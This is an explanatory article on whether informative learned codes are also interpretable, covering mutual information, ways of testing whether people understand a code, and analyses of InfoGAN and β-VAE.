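# Are informative representations more interpretable?

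## What informative and interpretable mean for a learned code

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that turns raw inputs, such as images or sentences, into lists of numbers or symbols that are easier to work with. Each list is called a representation, or code, and each entry in it is a coordinate, or unit. In most modern systems, what each coordinate stands for is learned in training rather than chosen in advance, and the code is then called a latent code.

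People who build such codes usually want them to be informative, meaning that the code keeps what was in the input, and interpretable, meaning that a person can say what its parts stand for and use that understanding. Much of the field expects codes with one property to have the other. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reports the common wish that a good representation should hold all the information in the input "in a compact and interpretable structure". *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI models, lists a score based on the opposite assumption, in which *less* information about the input counts as better because a readable summary leaves out detail.

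The question matters because a code can be trained to be informative without human labels, while interpretability takes people a long time to assess. In *Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization*, Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder (the network that produces the code) together with a second network that learns to tell matching pairs of image and code from mismatched ones. The images supply all the pairs. Interpretability has no such automatic training signal. In the user study of *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants needed 25 minutes on average to work through two units of a code for images. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined codes with between 4,000 and 128,000 units. At the pace of the user study, the smallest of these would take one person more than 800 hours. If more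 informative codes were also more interpretable, training for informativeness would improve interpretability without that human work.

### Two codes for four pictures

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable's value. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x). For example, if X is a picture of a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square, each with probability 1/4, its entropy is 2 bits, the same as that of two fair coin flips.

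The mutual information between X and Z is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. It is given by I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Z) is the entropy left in X once Z is known. Suppose code A describes each picture by its colour (red 0, blue 1) and then its shape (circle 0, square 1). Code B also has shape as its second coordinate, but its first is colour XOR shape, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match.

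| Picture | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Red square | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Blue circle | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Blue square | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both codes give every picture its own label, so both carry 2 bits about the picture. The first coordinate of each code carries 1 bit, since it narrows four candidates to two. But if the first coordinate of B is 0, the picture is either a red circle or a blue square, so its colour and its shape are each still a fifty-fifty guess. The coordinate carries 1 bit about the picture but zero bits about its colour and zero about its shape. The two coordinates of B together determine the colour, but a reader has to combine them to find it.

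A person can learn "0 means red circle or blue square" when there are only four pictures, but the description has to mention both properties, and the difficulty grows quickly with more properties. A coordinate that XORs ten yes-or-no properties is 0 for 512 of the 1,024 combinations, and knowing any nine of the properties doesn't help predict it.

Code B's two coordinates are independent and each is 0 half the time, exactly as in code A, so no statistic of the codes alone can distinguish them. Locatello and colleagues proved the continuous counterpart. Given two or more independent factors with a smooth distribution, infinitely many invertible transformations make every new coordinate depend on every factor almost everywhere, yet leave the joint distribution unchanged. An algorithm given only the data therefore cannot determine which version it has found. They leave open the possibility of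 learning something like code A, because real data and real network designs have structure that may favour it. Any preference for code A has to come from that structure, because both codes carry the same number of bits.

### Why rewriting loses nothing and processing adds nothing

A and B tie because an invertible rewriting leaves mutual information unchanged. If Z and Z′ can each be computed from the other, then H(X|Z′) = H(X|Z), and subtracting either from H(X) gives the same result. In B, for example, XORing the first coordinate with the second recovers colour. For continuous codes, densities replace probabilities, and *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) gives a short proof. Stretching or bending an axis multiplies the joint density p(x,z) and the product p(x)p(z) by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. Mutual information is the average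 logarithm of that ratio, so it stays the same.

The second rule is the data processing inequality. Let Y be some property of the world, X the input and Z a code that depends on Y only through X. Then I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X). To see why, expand the information that X and Z jointly carry about Y in two orders:

I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

The second term on the left is zero, because a code computed from the input adds no information once the input is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. Replacing Y with X gives I(X;Z) ≤ H(X). The raw input reaches that limit, so no code is more informative than the input itself.

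So a code's readability must depend on more than its informativeness, or nobody would need codes at all. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the raw file. They say the dump contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person of the danger. They also trained linear probes, small models that predict a property from a network's internal numbers, to predict the object class at successive layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. These probes read one pooled number per channel, so the fairest comparison is between layers with the same number of channels. Across the six layers with 1,024 channels, the probe's error fell from 77% to 51%, even though information about the class cannot increase from one layer to the next.

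*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) holds the information fixed by using encoders that are invertible by construction, so they preserve all the information in the top half of a handwritten digit whatever their weights. A linear classifier on the raw pixels identifies the digit correctly about 85% of the time. Training an encoder to maximize a standard estimate of mutual information raised that accuracy, even though the true mutual information stayed constant. Training an encoder of the same design to make classification as hard as possible brought accuracy below that of the raw pixels, again without losing information. Mutual information therefore can't explain why some of these codes were easier to classify than others, though ease of linear classification is at most related to interpretability for a person.

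A real-valued code that copies a continuous input without noise has infinite mutual information with that input because, as *Partial Information Decomposition via Deficiency for Multivariate Gaussians* (2021) explains, the copy reveals infinitely many unknown digits. Any finite figure for such a code therefore depends on how much noise the analyst assumes or how coarsely they round the values.

### Information about what?

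Three quantities go by similar names, and arguments about interpretability often slide from one to another.

Informativeness ordinarily means I(X;Z), the information a code Z carries about the input X. I(Y;Z) is the information it carries about a named factor Y, a property that people have a word for, such as colour or size. The two amounts can differ enormously. Whether a photograph contains a lion is at most one bit, as Alain and Bengio note, while its pixels hold far more. A code could keep that bit and drop everything else, or the reverse.

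*Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (Do and Tran, 2019) defines a coordinate z as informative if its mutual information with the input is high, and as fully interpretable with respect to a factor y if I(z;y) = H(z) = H(y), so that the coordinate and the factor determine each other. The first coordinate of code A meets the second definition for colour because all three quantities are 1 bit. The first coordinate of code B does not, because I(z;y) is 0 while H(z) and H(y) are both 1 bit. Do and Tran add that informative and mutually independent coordinates still need not be interpretable to people, and that someone has to supply the list of concepts. That last requirement seems right, but it limits the definition to factors that somebody has already thought to label. Eastwood and Williams, in an influential 2018 scheme, used "informativeness" differently,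 for how well a code predicts the named factors rather than how much information it carries about the input.

Researchers estimate factor information with probes. According to *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023), training a probe with the usual loss amounts to maximising an estimate of the mutual information between the label and the layer, and the estimate depends on the probe's power. The mutual information gap compares factor information across coordinates to score whether each factor has its own coordinate.

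Pointwise mutual information measures co-occurrence between words. For two words v and w, it is log [p(v,w) / (p(v)p(w))], which is positive when they appear in the same texts more often than expected by chance. It is called pointwise because it uses the same ratio as mutual information, but for a single pair of values instead of an average over all pairs. Both variables are words in a corpus, so the measure does not involve a learned code. Researchers often score topic models, which describe a document as a mixture of word lists, with a normalised version called NPMI. A high score means that the words on a list tend to occur together. It does not measure how much of a document the mixture preserves.

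### From reconstruction to bits

Mutual information is hard to estimate when inputs have thousands of dimensions. Tschannen and colleagues cite a result that a guaranteed lower bound on entropy, with no assumptions about the distribution, requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the bound. Most work therefore trains a decoder to rebuild the input from the code and measures how close it comes. Hjelm and colleagues relate reconstruction error to mutual information as I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) − R, where R is the expected reconstruction error on a logarithmic scale. So good reconstruction guarantees that the code is informative about the input, but poor reconstruction may only mean that the decoder is poor.

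The usual yardstick is explained variance, R². Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give its complement: the average squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the average squared distance of the original from its mean. In one special case R² converts exactly into bits. Let the input be a single number with a Gaussian distribution of variance σ², whose entropy is ½ log2(2πeσ²). If the code leaves a Gaussian error of variance (1 − R²)σ², the remaining entropy is ½ log2(2πe(1 − R²)σ²). Subtracting gives

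I = −½ log2(1 − R²)

An explained variance of 71% leaves 0.29 of the variance unexplained, and half of −log2(0.29) is about 0.89 bits. Bits don't rise in proportion to explained variance, because each further bit requires cutting the unexplained variance to a quarter. Explaining 50% of the variance corresponds to 0.5 bits, 90% to 1.66 bits and 99% to 3.32 bits.

Outside the Gaussian case, the formula can be badly wrong. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger had claimed that a correlation always implies at least this much information, but *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) withdrew the claim. In its counterexample, nearly all the data sit at one point and a small fraction ε form a tight cloud somewhere else. The correlation can be arbitrarily close to 1, yet the mutual information never exceeds the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε, which is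 about 0.08 bits for ε = 1%. The formula can also give too low a value. In gene expression data, Foster and Grassberger found pairs of genes with clearly visible dependence but a rank correlation under 0.1.

With many dimensions, a more ordinary problem is that R² weights each direction by its variance and mutual information does not. For example, an input might consist of two independent Gaussian numbers with variances 99 and 1. A code that recovers three quarters of the first number's variance and nothing of the second explains 74% of the total variance and carries 1 bit. A code that recovers 99.9% of the second number's variance and nothing of the first explains 1% of the total but carries about 5 bits.

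Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, compared explained variance with information in cases where they could compute the information exactly. On tiny black-and-white image patches the two mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for the best possible decoder and 0.85 for a linear one, whose score reflects usable information (what a reader of limited ability can extract) more than the total. They often disagreed on Gaussian models of four layers of an image network. Trained filters carried less information than random ones in three of the four layers (206 bits against 261 in one), but in two of those three they gave the better reconstruction when noise was low. Explained variance is therefore a reasonable stand-in for information when codes keep roughly the same aspects of the input, but it is less reliable when they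 keep different ones, and those tend to be the interesting comparisons.

### Ways of testing whether people understand a code

Interpretability has no formula that does without a reader, so every measurement of it is a test that somebody, or some model, takes.

One way to judge whether a unit is interpretable is to ask people. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no background in the field looked at images that showed what a unit responds to and answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether it was interpretable. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two experienced researchers rated how plausible the proposed meanings of 40 units were, and their ratings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.865. Ratings like these don't check whether the raters are right, and two people can find the same wrong explanation plausible. Barez and colleagues also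 warn that an explanation that is clear to specialists in network internals may be opaque to experts in the subject matter, or vice versa.

An intruder test is harder to fake. Chang and colleagues introduced it for topic models in 2009, showing people a list of words from one topic plus one word from outside it, and checking whether they could spot the outsider. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to the units of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The reader sees four text snippets that activate a unit and one that does not. Taking the test themselves on 56 units, they picked the intruder 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time where the unit was most active. Nobody has to put the pattern into words, which they count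 as an advantage. But success shows only that the snippets share something, which may be shallow. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the test to a model of protein structure, with a language model as the reader. A crude rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted scored 36%, slightly better than the language model's 34%.

A more demanding test is whether a person can use a description of a unit, or of a whole model, to predict what it will do on a new input. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, call this the more common way to measure interpretability. Barez and colleagues define the score as accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. The subtraction is important because people get many such questions right by common sense. In *Explanations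 that Transfer* (2026), the averaged answers of five medical experts were correct for 27 of 30 passages about whether a unit would respond. The units came from the 60 that had already scored highest for interpretability, so the result is weak evidence about the rest. Predicting when a unit is active also doesn't show how the unit affects the model's output. Ross and colleagues object, too, that participants can often guess the answers to multiple-choice questions without engaging with the model.

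Ross and colleagues instead test whether people can control the code. A participant gets a slider for each coordinate of an image generator's code and moves the sliders until the picture matches a target. The participant sees the whole code at once and gets immediate feedback. However, the test needs a model that turns codes back into something visible, and a distance measure that someone must tune for each kind of data. A patient participant might also match the target by watching the distance shrink, without knowing what the sliders mean. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but expect understanding to make people faster and more reliable.

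Because all of this is slow, much recent work uses language models instead. One model writes a description of a unit from examples, and another uses the description to predict when the unit is active. Agreement with people can be good. Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between a language model's intruder scores and their own. In *C²R* (2026), a model's individual predictions matched those of three annotators 97.3% of the time, though the resulting scores correlated at 0.74. The scores are less stable than these figures suggest. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the description and the wording. Together these choices changed the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did, although the design is usually what is being tested. For one common score on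 a small language model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%.

Except for the sliders, these tests mostly assess one unit at a time. Zhang and Wang point out that a code could pass all of them and still be unusable if thousands of individually meaningful units were active on a single input.

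## InfoGAN: making an image code informative in the hope of making it interpretable

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) bases a training method on the expectation, usually left implicit, that an informative code will also be interpretable. The method trains a model, without labels, to generate images from a code while raising the mutual information between the code and the image. Chen and colleagues write that this "results in interpretable representations".

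The idea of training for information is older. *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* (Linsker, 1988) proposed the infomax principle, which says that each layer of a perceptual network should develop so that its output carries as much information as possible about its input, given noise and limits on what the cells can do. These constraints are part of the principle because a layer without them could simply copy its input. In Linsker's earlier simulations, a simple learning rule produced cells that responded to contrast and to the orientation of edges, much as cells early in the mammalian visual pathway do. Under certain conditions, the same rule also preserved the most information. In a later paper, Linsker described the implicit goal of such learning as representing the salient features of the input "in a more useful form".

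### A code that the generator can ignore

InfoGAN extends the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

V(D,G) = E_real[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

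For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_G(x)), where p_real and p_G are the distributions of real and generated images. When the two distributions match, D(x) is 1/2 everywhere, so the discriminator does no better than chance.

V does not constrain how the generator uses any particular entry of z, so an entry might control the tilt of a digit or slightly affect many properties. Chen and colleagues therefore split the input into noise z and a short code c, whose coordinates they hoped would correspond to nameable properties. But a GAN can reach the best possible V even if its output does not depend on c, so that p_G(x|c) = p_G(x). The mutual information I(c;G(z,c)) is then zero, which means that the code carries no information about the image. To prevent this, they subtract λI(c;G(z,c)) from the quantity that the generator minimises, where λ sets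 the weight of the new term.

Computing that term directly is impractical. Writing x for the generated image,

I(c;x) = H(c) − H(c|x) = H(c) + E[log P(c|x)]

H(c) is known, because the designer chooses the distribution of c. P(c|x), the probability that code c produced image x, is not, since finding it would mean considering every noise vector that could have led to x. Chen and colleagues approximate it with another network, Q(c|x), which guesses the code from the image. For any image,

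E[log P(c|x)] = E[log Q(c|x)] + KL(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x))

where both averages are over codes drawn from P(c|x). The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Dropping it gives a lower bound:

I(c;x) ≥ L(G,Q) = E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c)

One difficulty remains, because the average still seems to require codes drawn from the unknown P(c|x). It does not, because drawing a code first and generating an image from it gives pairs with the same joint distribution as drawing the image first and then a code that could have produced it. The generator supplies as many such pairs as training needs. The full objective is

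min over G and Q, max over D: V(D,G) − λL(G,Q)

This is the reconstruction bound from the previous section in reverse, with a network reconstructing the code from the image. The gap between L and the true mutual information is the average divergence between P and Q, so the closer Q is to P, the tighter the bound. In most of the experiments, Q shares all its convolutional layers (which detect local patterns in the image) with D, so it adds almost no computation.

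### What the code learned from handwritten digits

The best-known results come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. With a code that took ten values with equal probability, L quickly reached H(c) = ln 10, about 2.30 nats (3.32 bits), which is the most a ten-valued code can carry. Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary GAN with a Q network attached but no reward for information, and found little mutual information between code and image.

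InfoGAN then combined the ten-way code with two continuous coordinates, each uniform between −1 and 1, and 62 noise variables. Changing the ten-way code usually changed the digit. Matching each of its values to a digit after training gave a classifier with a 5% error rate. One continuous coordinate controlled the digit's rotation and the other its width. Both still gave sensible images at values up to 2, twice the range used in training.

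Apart from the error rate, the evidence of interpretability comes from Chen and colleagues' own inspection of the images. They varied one coordinate at a time, printed the results in rows and named the property that changed. For each property of computer-generated faces and chairs, they showed whichever of five training runs most resembled the results of an earlier method that used supervision. They also set learning rates, and often λ, separately for different properties. Some of the resemblance to human concepts may therefore come from the researchers' choices. Ross and colleagues later tested InfoGAN with human participants in the slider study, described in a later section.

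### Ten equal groups of anything

A code can reach 2.30 nats without representing digits. The images can be divided into any ten groups, each with probability 1/10, with the generator responding to code value k by drawing a realistic image from group k. Over all ten values, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, so the discriminator can do no better than chance. Each image belongs to exactly one group, so a good enough Q recovers the code with certainty. H(c|x) is therefore zero, and the mutual information is ln 10. The groups could be ten ranges of tilt, ten ranges of stroke thickness or ten sets of unrelated images. There are more than 10^85 ways to divide 100 images into ten groups of ten. If the images include ten examples of each digit, only one of those ways sorts them by digit.

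These solutions differ in how much information the code carries about the *digit*. If the ten digits are equally common and guessing the digit from the code has a 5% error rate, then by Fano's inequality the code carries at least 1.99 nats about the digit. A code for tilt might carry almost none, yet InfoGAN's objective would score it just as highly.

The continuous coordinates have the same problem. If c₂ controls rotation and c₃ controls width, we could replace c₂ with c₂ + c₃, wrapped to stay between −1 and 1. The new pair is still uniform and independent, and Q can still recover it, but changing c₃ alone now changes both rotation and width. Locatello and colleagues proved the general form of this ambiguity. *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2019) likewise notes that a fully entangled code can have infinite mutual information with the image.

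Chen and colleagues recognized the general difficulty, writing that it is "easy to construct perfect generative models with arbitrarily bad representations". They also note that a good representation need not help with an unnatural task, such as deciding whether the number of red pixels in an image is even or odd. If half the images have an even number, this parity would be a maximally informative two-valued code.

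Linsker's work already contained a version of the ten-group argument. In one toy model, the input is a point in a plane, noise shifts it by up to a distance ν, and the output records only which region it lands in. For inputs spread evenly over an area A, and low noise, the information is approximately

R ≈ −Σ (A_M/A) log(A_M/A) − (γν/A) Σ s_M

where region M has area A_M and border length s_M, and γ depends on the kind of noise. The first sum is largest when all the regions have equal areas, whatever their shape, and for ten regions that maximum is ln 10. Only the second sum favours compact regions, and it vanishes without noise. Linsker adds that infomax tends to encode the attributes that vary most relative to the noise, and those need not be the ones that people care about.

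Mukherjee, Asnani and colleagues (2018) found something similar in *ClusterGAN*, which also trained a GAN so that a second network could recover a discrete code from the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, one code value produced images with blue backgrounds, mixing aeroplanes, birds and ships. A person can easily name "blue background", so that group is interpretable even though it doesn't match the labels. Agreement with labels is therefore a stricter test than interpretability in one respect, because it covers only one of the ways a group could make sense.

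### What else could have selected the digits

If the objective does not favor digits over other groups of equal size, something else must explain the MNIST result, and one candidate is the number of values in the code. Chen and colleagues chose ten because they knew there are ten digits. Mukherjee and colleagues varied this number in ClusterGAN and measured purity, the share of images that belong to the most common digit in their group. Purity was 95% with ten groups, 90% with eleven and 84% with thirteen. Most of that drop follows from the number of groups, because thirteen equal groups of ten equally common digits cannot have a purity above about 84%. So a code with the wrong number of values, all used equally, could not have matched the digits however well training went.

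The code's equal probabilities matter too, because they match MNIST, which has roughly the same number of images of each digit. *Elastic-InfoGAN* (Ojha, Singh and colleagues, 2019) made some classes much more common than others and found that InfoGAN's groups became redundant or incoherent. Giving InfoGAN the true class proportions did not reliably fix this. It usually helped more to add a loss that makes Q produce similar internal features for an image and a slightly altered copy, such as a rotated or mirrored one, and different features for different images. The table gives the normalised mutual information (from 0 to 1) between code and class on unbalanced data.

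| Method | Digits | Faces | Cars | Chairs | Mixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, equal proportions | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.499 | 0.253 | 0.638 |
| InfoGAN, true proportions | 0.783 | 0.694 | 0.451 | 0.174 | 0.549 |
| InfoGAN, true proportions and added loss | 0.801 | 0.742 | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.531 |
| Elastic-InfoGAN, learned proportions and added loss | 0.889 | 0.792 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.790 |

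The second and third rows share the same mutual information term. The added loss uses no class labels, but it builds in a human judgement that a slightly rotated or mirrored car is still the same car. On cars and chairs, that judgement made far more difference than the correct proportions. Without it, some of the car groups corresponded to the direction the car was facing.

The networks' architecture is a third candidate. A convolutional generator can probably produce ten coherent shapes more easily than ten arbitrary jumbles, and Q uses the same features that D uses to recognise realistic images. Lin and colleagues attribute InfoGAN's reasonable performance to implementation choices that stabilise training and alter the stated objective. It is hard to tell from the published experiments how much each of these contributes. The result is also somewhat fragile. Mukherjee and colleagues ran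 Chen and colleagues' own code and found a purity of 89% on MNIST and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten types of clothing and accessories in place of digits. Both figures are the best of five runs.

### Where more information did help

Interpretability still requires some mutual information between the code and the image. If the generator's output doesn't depend on the code, then by the data processing inequality the code carries no information about any property of the image. In the ordinary GAN that Chen and colleagues trained for comparison, varying the ten-way code produced changes with no clear meaning.

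Lin and colleagues provide further evidence that the mutual information term is useful. They generated pairs of images that shared the value of one coordinate and trained a network to identify that coordinate, which rewards the generator for giving each coordinate a distinct effect. On simple shapes with known properties, adding this to InfoGAN raised a standard disentanglement score to 0.90, much higher than InfoGAN's score alone. In preliminary trials without the mutual information term, the score was poor, similar to the 0.39 of a related method that also lacked it.

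AnchorVAE, from *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation* (Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2018), matches the original assumption most closely. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder turns an image into a noisy code and a decoder rebuilds the image. Training penalises each coordinate of the code by an amount that, on average, is an upper bound on the coordinate's information about the image. β-VAE, the subject of the next section, changes the weight of this penalty for every coordinate. Gao and colleagues instead halved the weight for only five of the 2,048 coordinates, so storing information in those five was penalised less.

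In a model trained on photographs of celebrities, five coordinates of the code had the highest mutual information with the image, around 3.5 each. Varying them one at a time changed skin colour, the direction of the face, the smile, the amount of hair and the lighting, so all five were interpretable, at least in the judgement of the researchers who looked at the pictures.

The same experiment contains a counterexample. In an ordinary VAE with the same architecture, the two most informative coordinates had mutual information of 3.1 and 2.8. One mixed skin colour with hair, the other mixed emotion with the direction of the face, and the next three were similarly entangled. If being informative were enough to make a coordinate interpretable, these should have been nameable too. The difference between 3.1 and 3.5 seems too small to explain the change. A likelier explanation is that the model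 stored the main ways in which faces differ in the five coordinates where storing information was penalised less than in the other two thousand or so. On this explanation, where the model stored the information mattered more than how much it stored. Gao and colleagues describe the method as concentrating explanatory power in a few variables.

### Better estimates and worse codes

Experiments by Tschannen and colleagues suggest that InfoGAN's successors would not do better simply by estimating mutual information more accurately. Besides the invertible encoders of the previous section, they tested methods that maximise the estimated information between codes for the top and bottom halves of a digit. These estimates depend on a critic, a function that scores whether two codes belong together, and a more flexible critic can give a tighter lower bound on the information. The most flexible critic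 gave a tighter bound with one of the two estimators they tried, but the resulting codes were barely easier to classify than raw pixels. The codes that were easiest to classify came from a very simple critic, which gave the loosest bound.

In another test, they trained encoders to reach the same estimated information. Convolutional encoders clearly outperformed fully connected ones, though both designs reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels. In a third test, an encoder started out preserving its input almost perfectly. As the estimated information and classification accuracy rose, the encoder became harder to invert and suppressed much of the noise added to the images. Methods described as maximising information may therefore succeed partly by discarding it. All these tests used linear classification, so the results apply to human understanding only by analogy. The analogy to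 InfoGAN is fairly close, because a more powerful Q tightens the bound but can also decode a more tangled code, which a person would find harder to read.

For large codes, accurate estimates may not be available anyway. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a method computes a lower bound from N samples, with N at least 50, and is correct with 99% probability whatever the distribution, then its bound will with 96% probability be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats. As in the birthday paradox, N draws from a distribution with vastly more than N² equally likely outcomes will probably include no repeats. The same is true of a distribution with only a modest multiple of N² outcomes, whose entropy is about 2 ln N plus a constant. A sample without repeats therefore doesn't show which distribution it came from, and a guaranteed bound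 has to allow for the smaller entropy. With the 70,000 images of MNIST the limit is about 27 nats, or 39 bits, and certifying 200 bits would take around 10^29 images.

Even practical estimators, which offer weaker guarantees, can be unreliable. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that existing lower bounds become either strongly biased or highly variable when the true mutual information is large. One popular estimator can never exceed the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at once, which was 4.85 nats in the usual setting of Tschannen and colleagues' experiments. InfoGAN's ten-way code avoids these limits because its entropy is small and known exactly. The 2.30 nats are therefore a sound measurement, but they only weakly support the conclusion that the code represents digits.

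Recent work still starts from the same principle. *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) begins with infomax, applied to two altered views of the same input, and interprets it as making a code varied while keeping each view's code predictable from the other's. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) uses the same kind of variational bound to make the concepts in a system of several learning agents retain information about the overall state of their environment. The bound supports that use, but as in the ten-group argument, retaining this information does not ensure that a person can tell what each concept means. *IB-GAN* (2025) combines InfoGAN's objective with an information bottleneck, which limits how much information passes through the code.

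## β-VAE: limiting how much information an image code carries

β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalizes a model for putting information into its code, while InfoGAN rewards the model for doing so. Both methods aim for a code in which each coordinate follows one property that a person could name. If both work, the amount of information in the code can't fully explain why either does.

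### Two loss terms

β-VAE is a small change to the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ_j(x) and a standard deviation σ_j(x) for every coordinate j. The coordinate's value is then a random draw, z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and the decoder rebuilds the image from these values. Training minimises

−E[log p(x|z)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

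The first term is the reconstruction error. The second measures how far q(z|x), the distribution of codes for this image, is from a fixed prior p(z), normally a standard Gaussian in each coordinate. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a larger β.

With Gaussian distributions, the second term is the sum over coordinates of ½(μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²). A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to this term, but it is pure noise and doesn't help the decoder. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) compares the coordinates to noisy channels. To send information through a channel, the encoder must spread out the means or shrink the noise, and both increase the term. Suppose a coordinate's means have a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.99 across images, and its noise has variance 0.01. Its contribution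 to the term then averages ½ ln 100, or 2.30 nats. The coordinate carries exactly that much information, which happens to equal the capacity of InfoGAN's ten-way code.

### What β multiplies

The cost does not always equal the information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split it into three parts. Let n be the index of a training image and q(z) the distribution of codes over all images. Then

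log[q(z|n)/p(z)] = log[q(z|n)/q(z)] + log[q(z)/∏q(z_j)] + log[∏q(z_j)/p(z)]

and averaging over images and codes gives

average KL = I(z;n) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏q(z_j)) + Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

The first part is the mutual information between the code and the image. The second, called the total correlation, measures dependence among the coordinates and is zero when they are independent. The third measures each coordinate's mismatch with the prior. None of the three can be negative, so the average KL is an upper bound on the mutual information. β multiplies all three, so raising it above 1 penalises the mutual information more heavily, along with the other two parts.

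Chen, Li and colleagues proposed β-TCVAE, which raises only the weight on the total correlation and leaves the other two at 1. They argue that β-VAE succeeded because of the total correlation term. They also tried changing the other weights, but got the best results from changing only this one. If they are right, InfoGAN and β-VAE don't really conflict, because the useful part of β-VAE's penalty affected how the code divides its information among coordinates.

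Independence isn't enough either. In the background example, code A (colour, shape) and code B (colour XOR shape, shape) both have a total correlation of zero, so the extra penalty does not favour A.

### From a tidy code to an empty one

Burgess and colleagues trained models on images of a blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1, the model spread these two factors over four coordinates, and small changes to a coordinate sometimes made the spot jump or split in two. With β = 150, it used two coordinates, and the spot moved smoothly. Judging by the pictures, the tighter limit on information made the code more readable in this case.

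They also examined what a model encodes first when its capacity is limited. Using images of simple white shapes, they gradually raised the permitted KL from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions captured only position. They also captured size by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Because the model received the true factors as its input, the experiment shows which factors are worth encoding first, but it doesn't show that a model would find them on its own.

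Their explanation for why coordinates line up with factors starts from this ordering. Factors that matter more for reconstruction should be encoded more precisely. The encoder can set the noise separately for each coordinate but cannot correlate it between coordinates, so the easiest way to give two factors different precision is to put them in different coordinates. The explanation seems weaker for factors that matter equally, such as horizontal and vertical position, which received equal shares of capacity in the experiment.

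If β is too high, the code carries no information about the image. This is called posterior collapse, and it means that q(z|x) equals the prior for every image. For Gaussian data, take one direction in which the data vary. Let v be the variance of the data in that direction, s the variance of the decoder's noise, and D the variance of the reconstruction error. This direction adds D/(2s) to the loss for reconstruction and β × ½ ln(v/D) for information. The total is lowest at D = βs. The code therefore carries ½ ln(v/(βs)) nats about this direction if βs is below v, and none if it is above.

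As β rises, directions drop out of the code, starting with those of smallest variance. Once the product βs exceeds the largest variance in the data, the code carries no information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same threshold for nonlinear networks in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* by finding when the solution with an empty code becomes stable. For their version of the Fashion-MNIST clothing images, with s = 1, the largest variance was 22.15, and the KL term fell to zero at about β = 22.15, as predicted. By the Gaussian formula, the direction of largest variance would carry 1.55 nats at β = 1 and 0.86 nats at β = 4.

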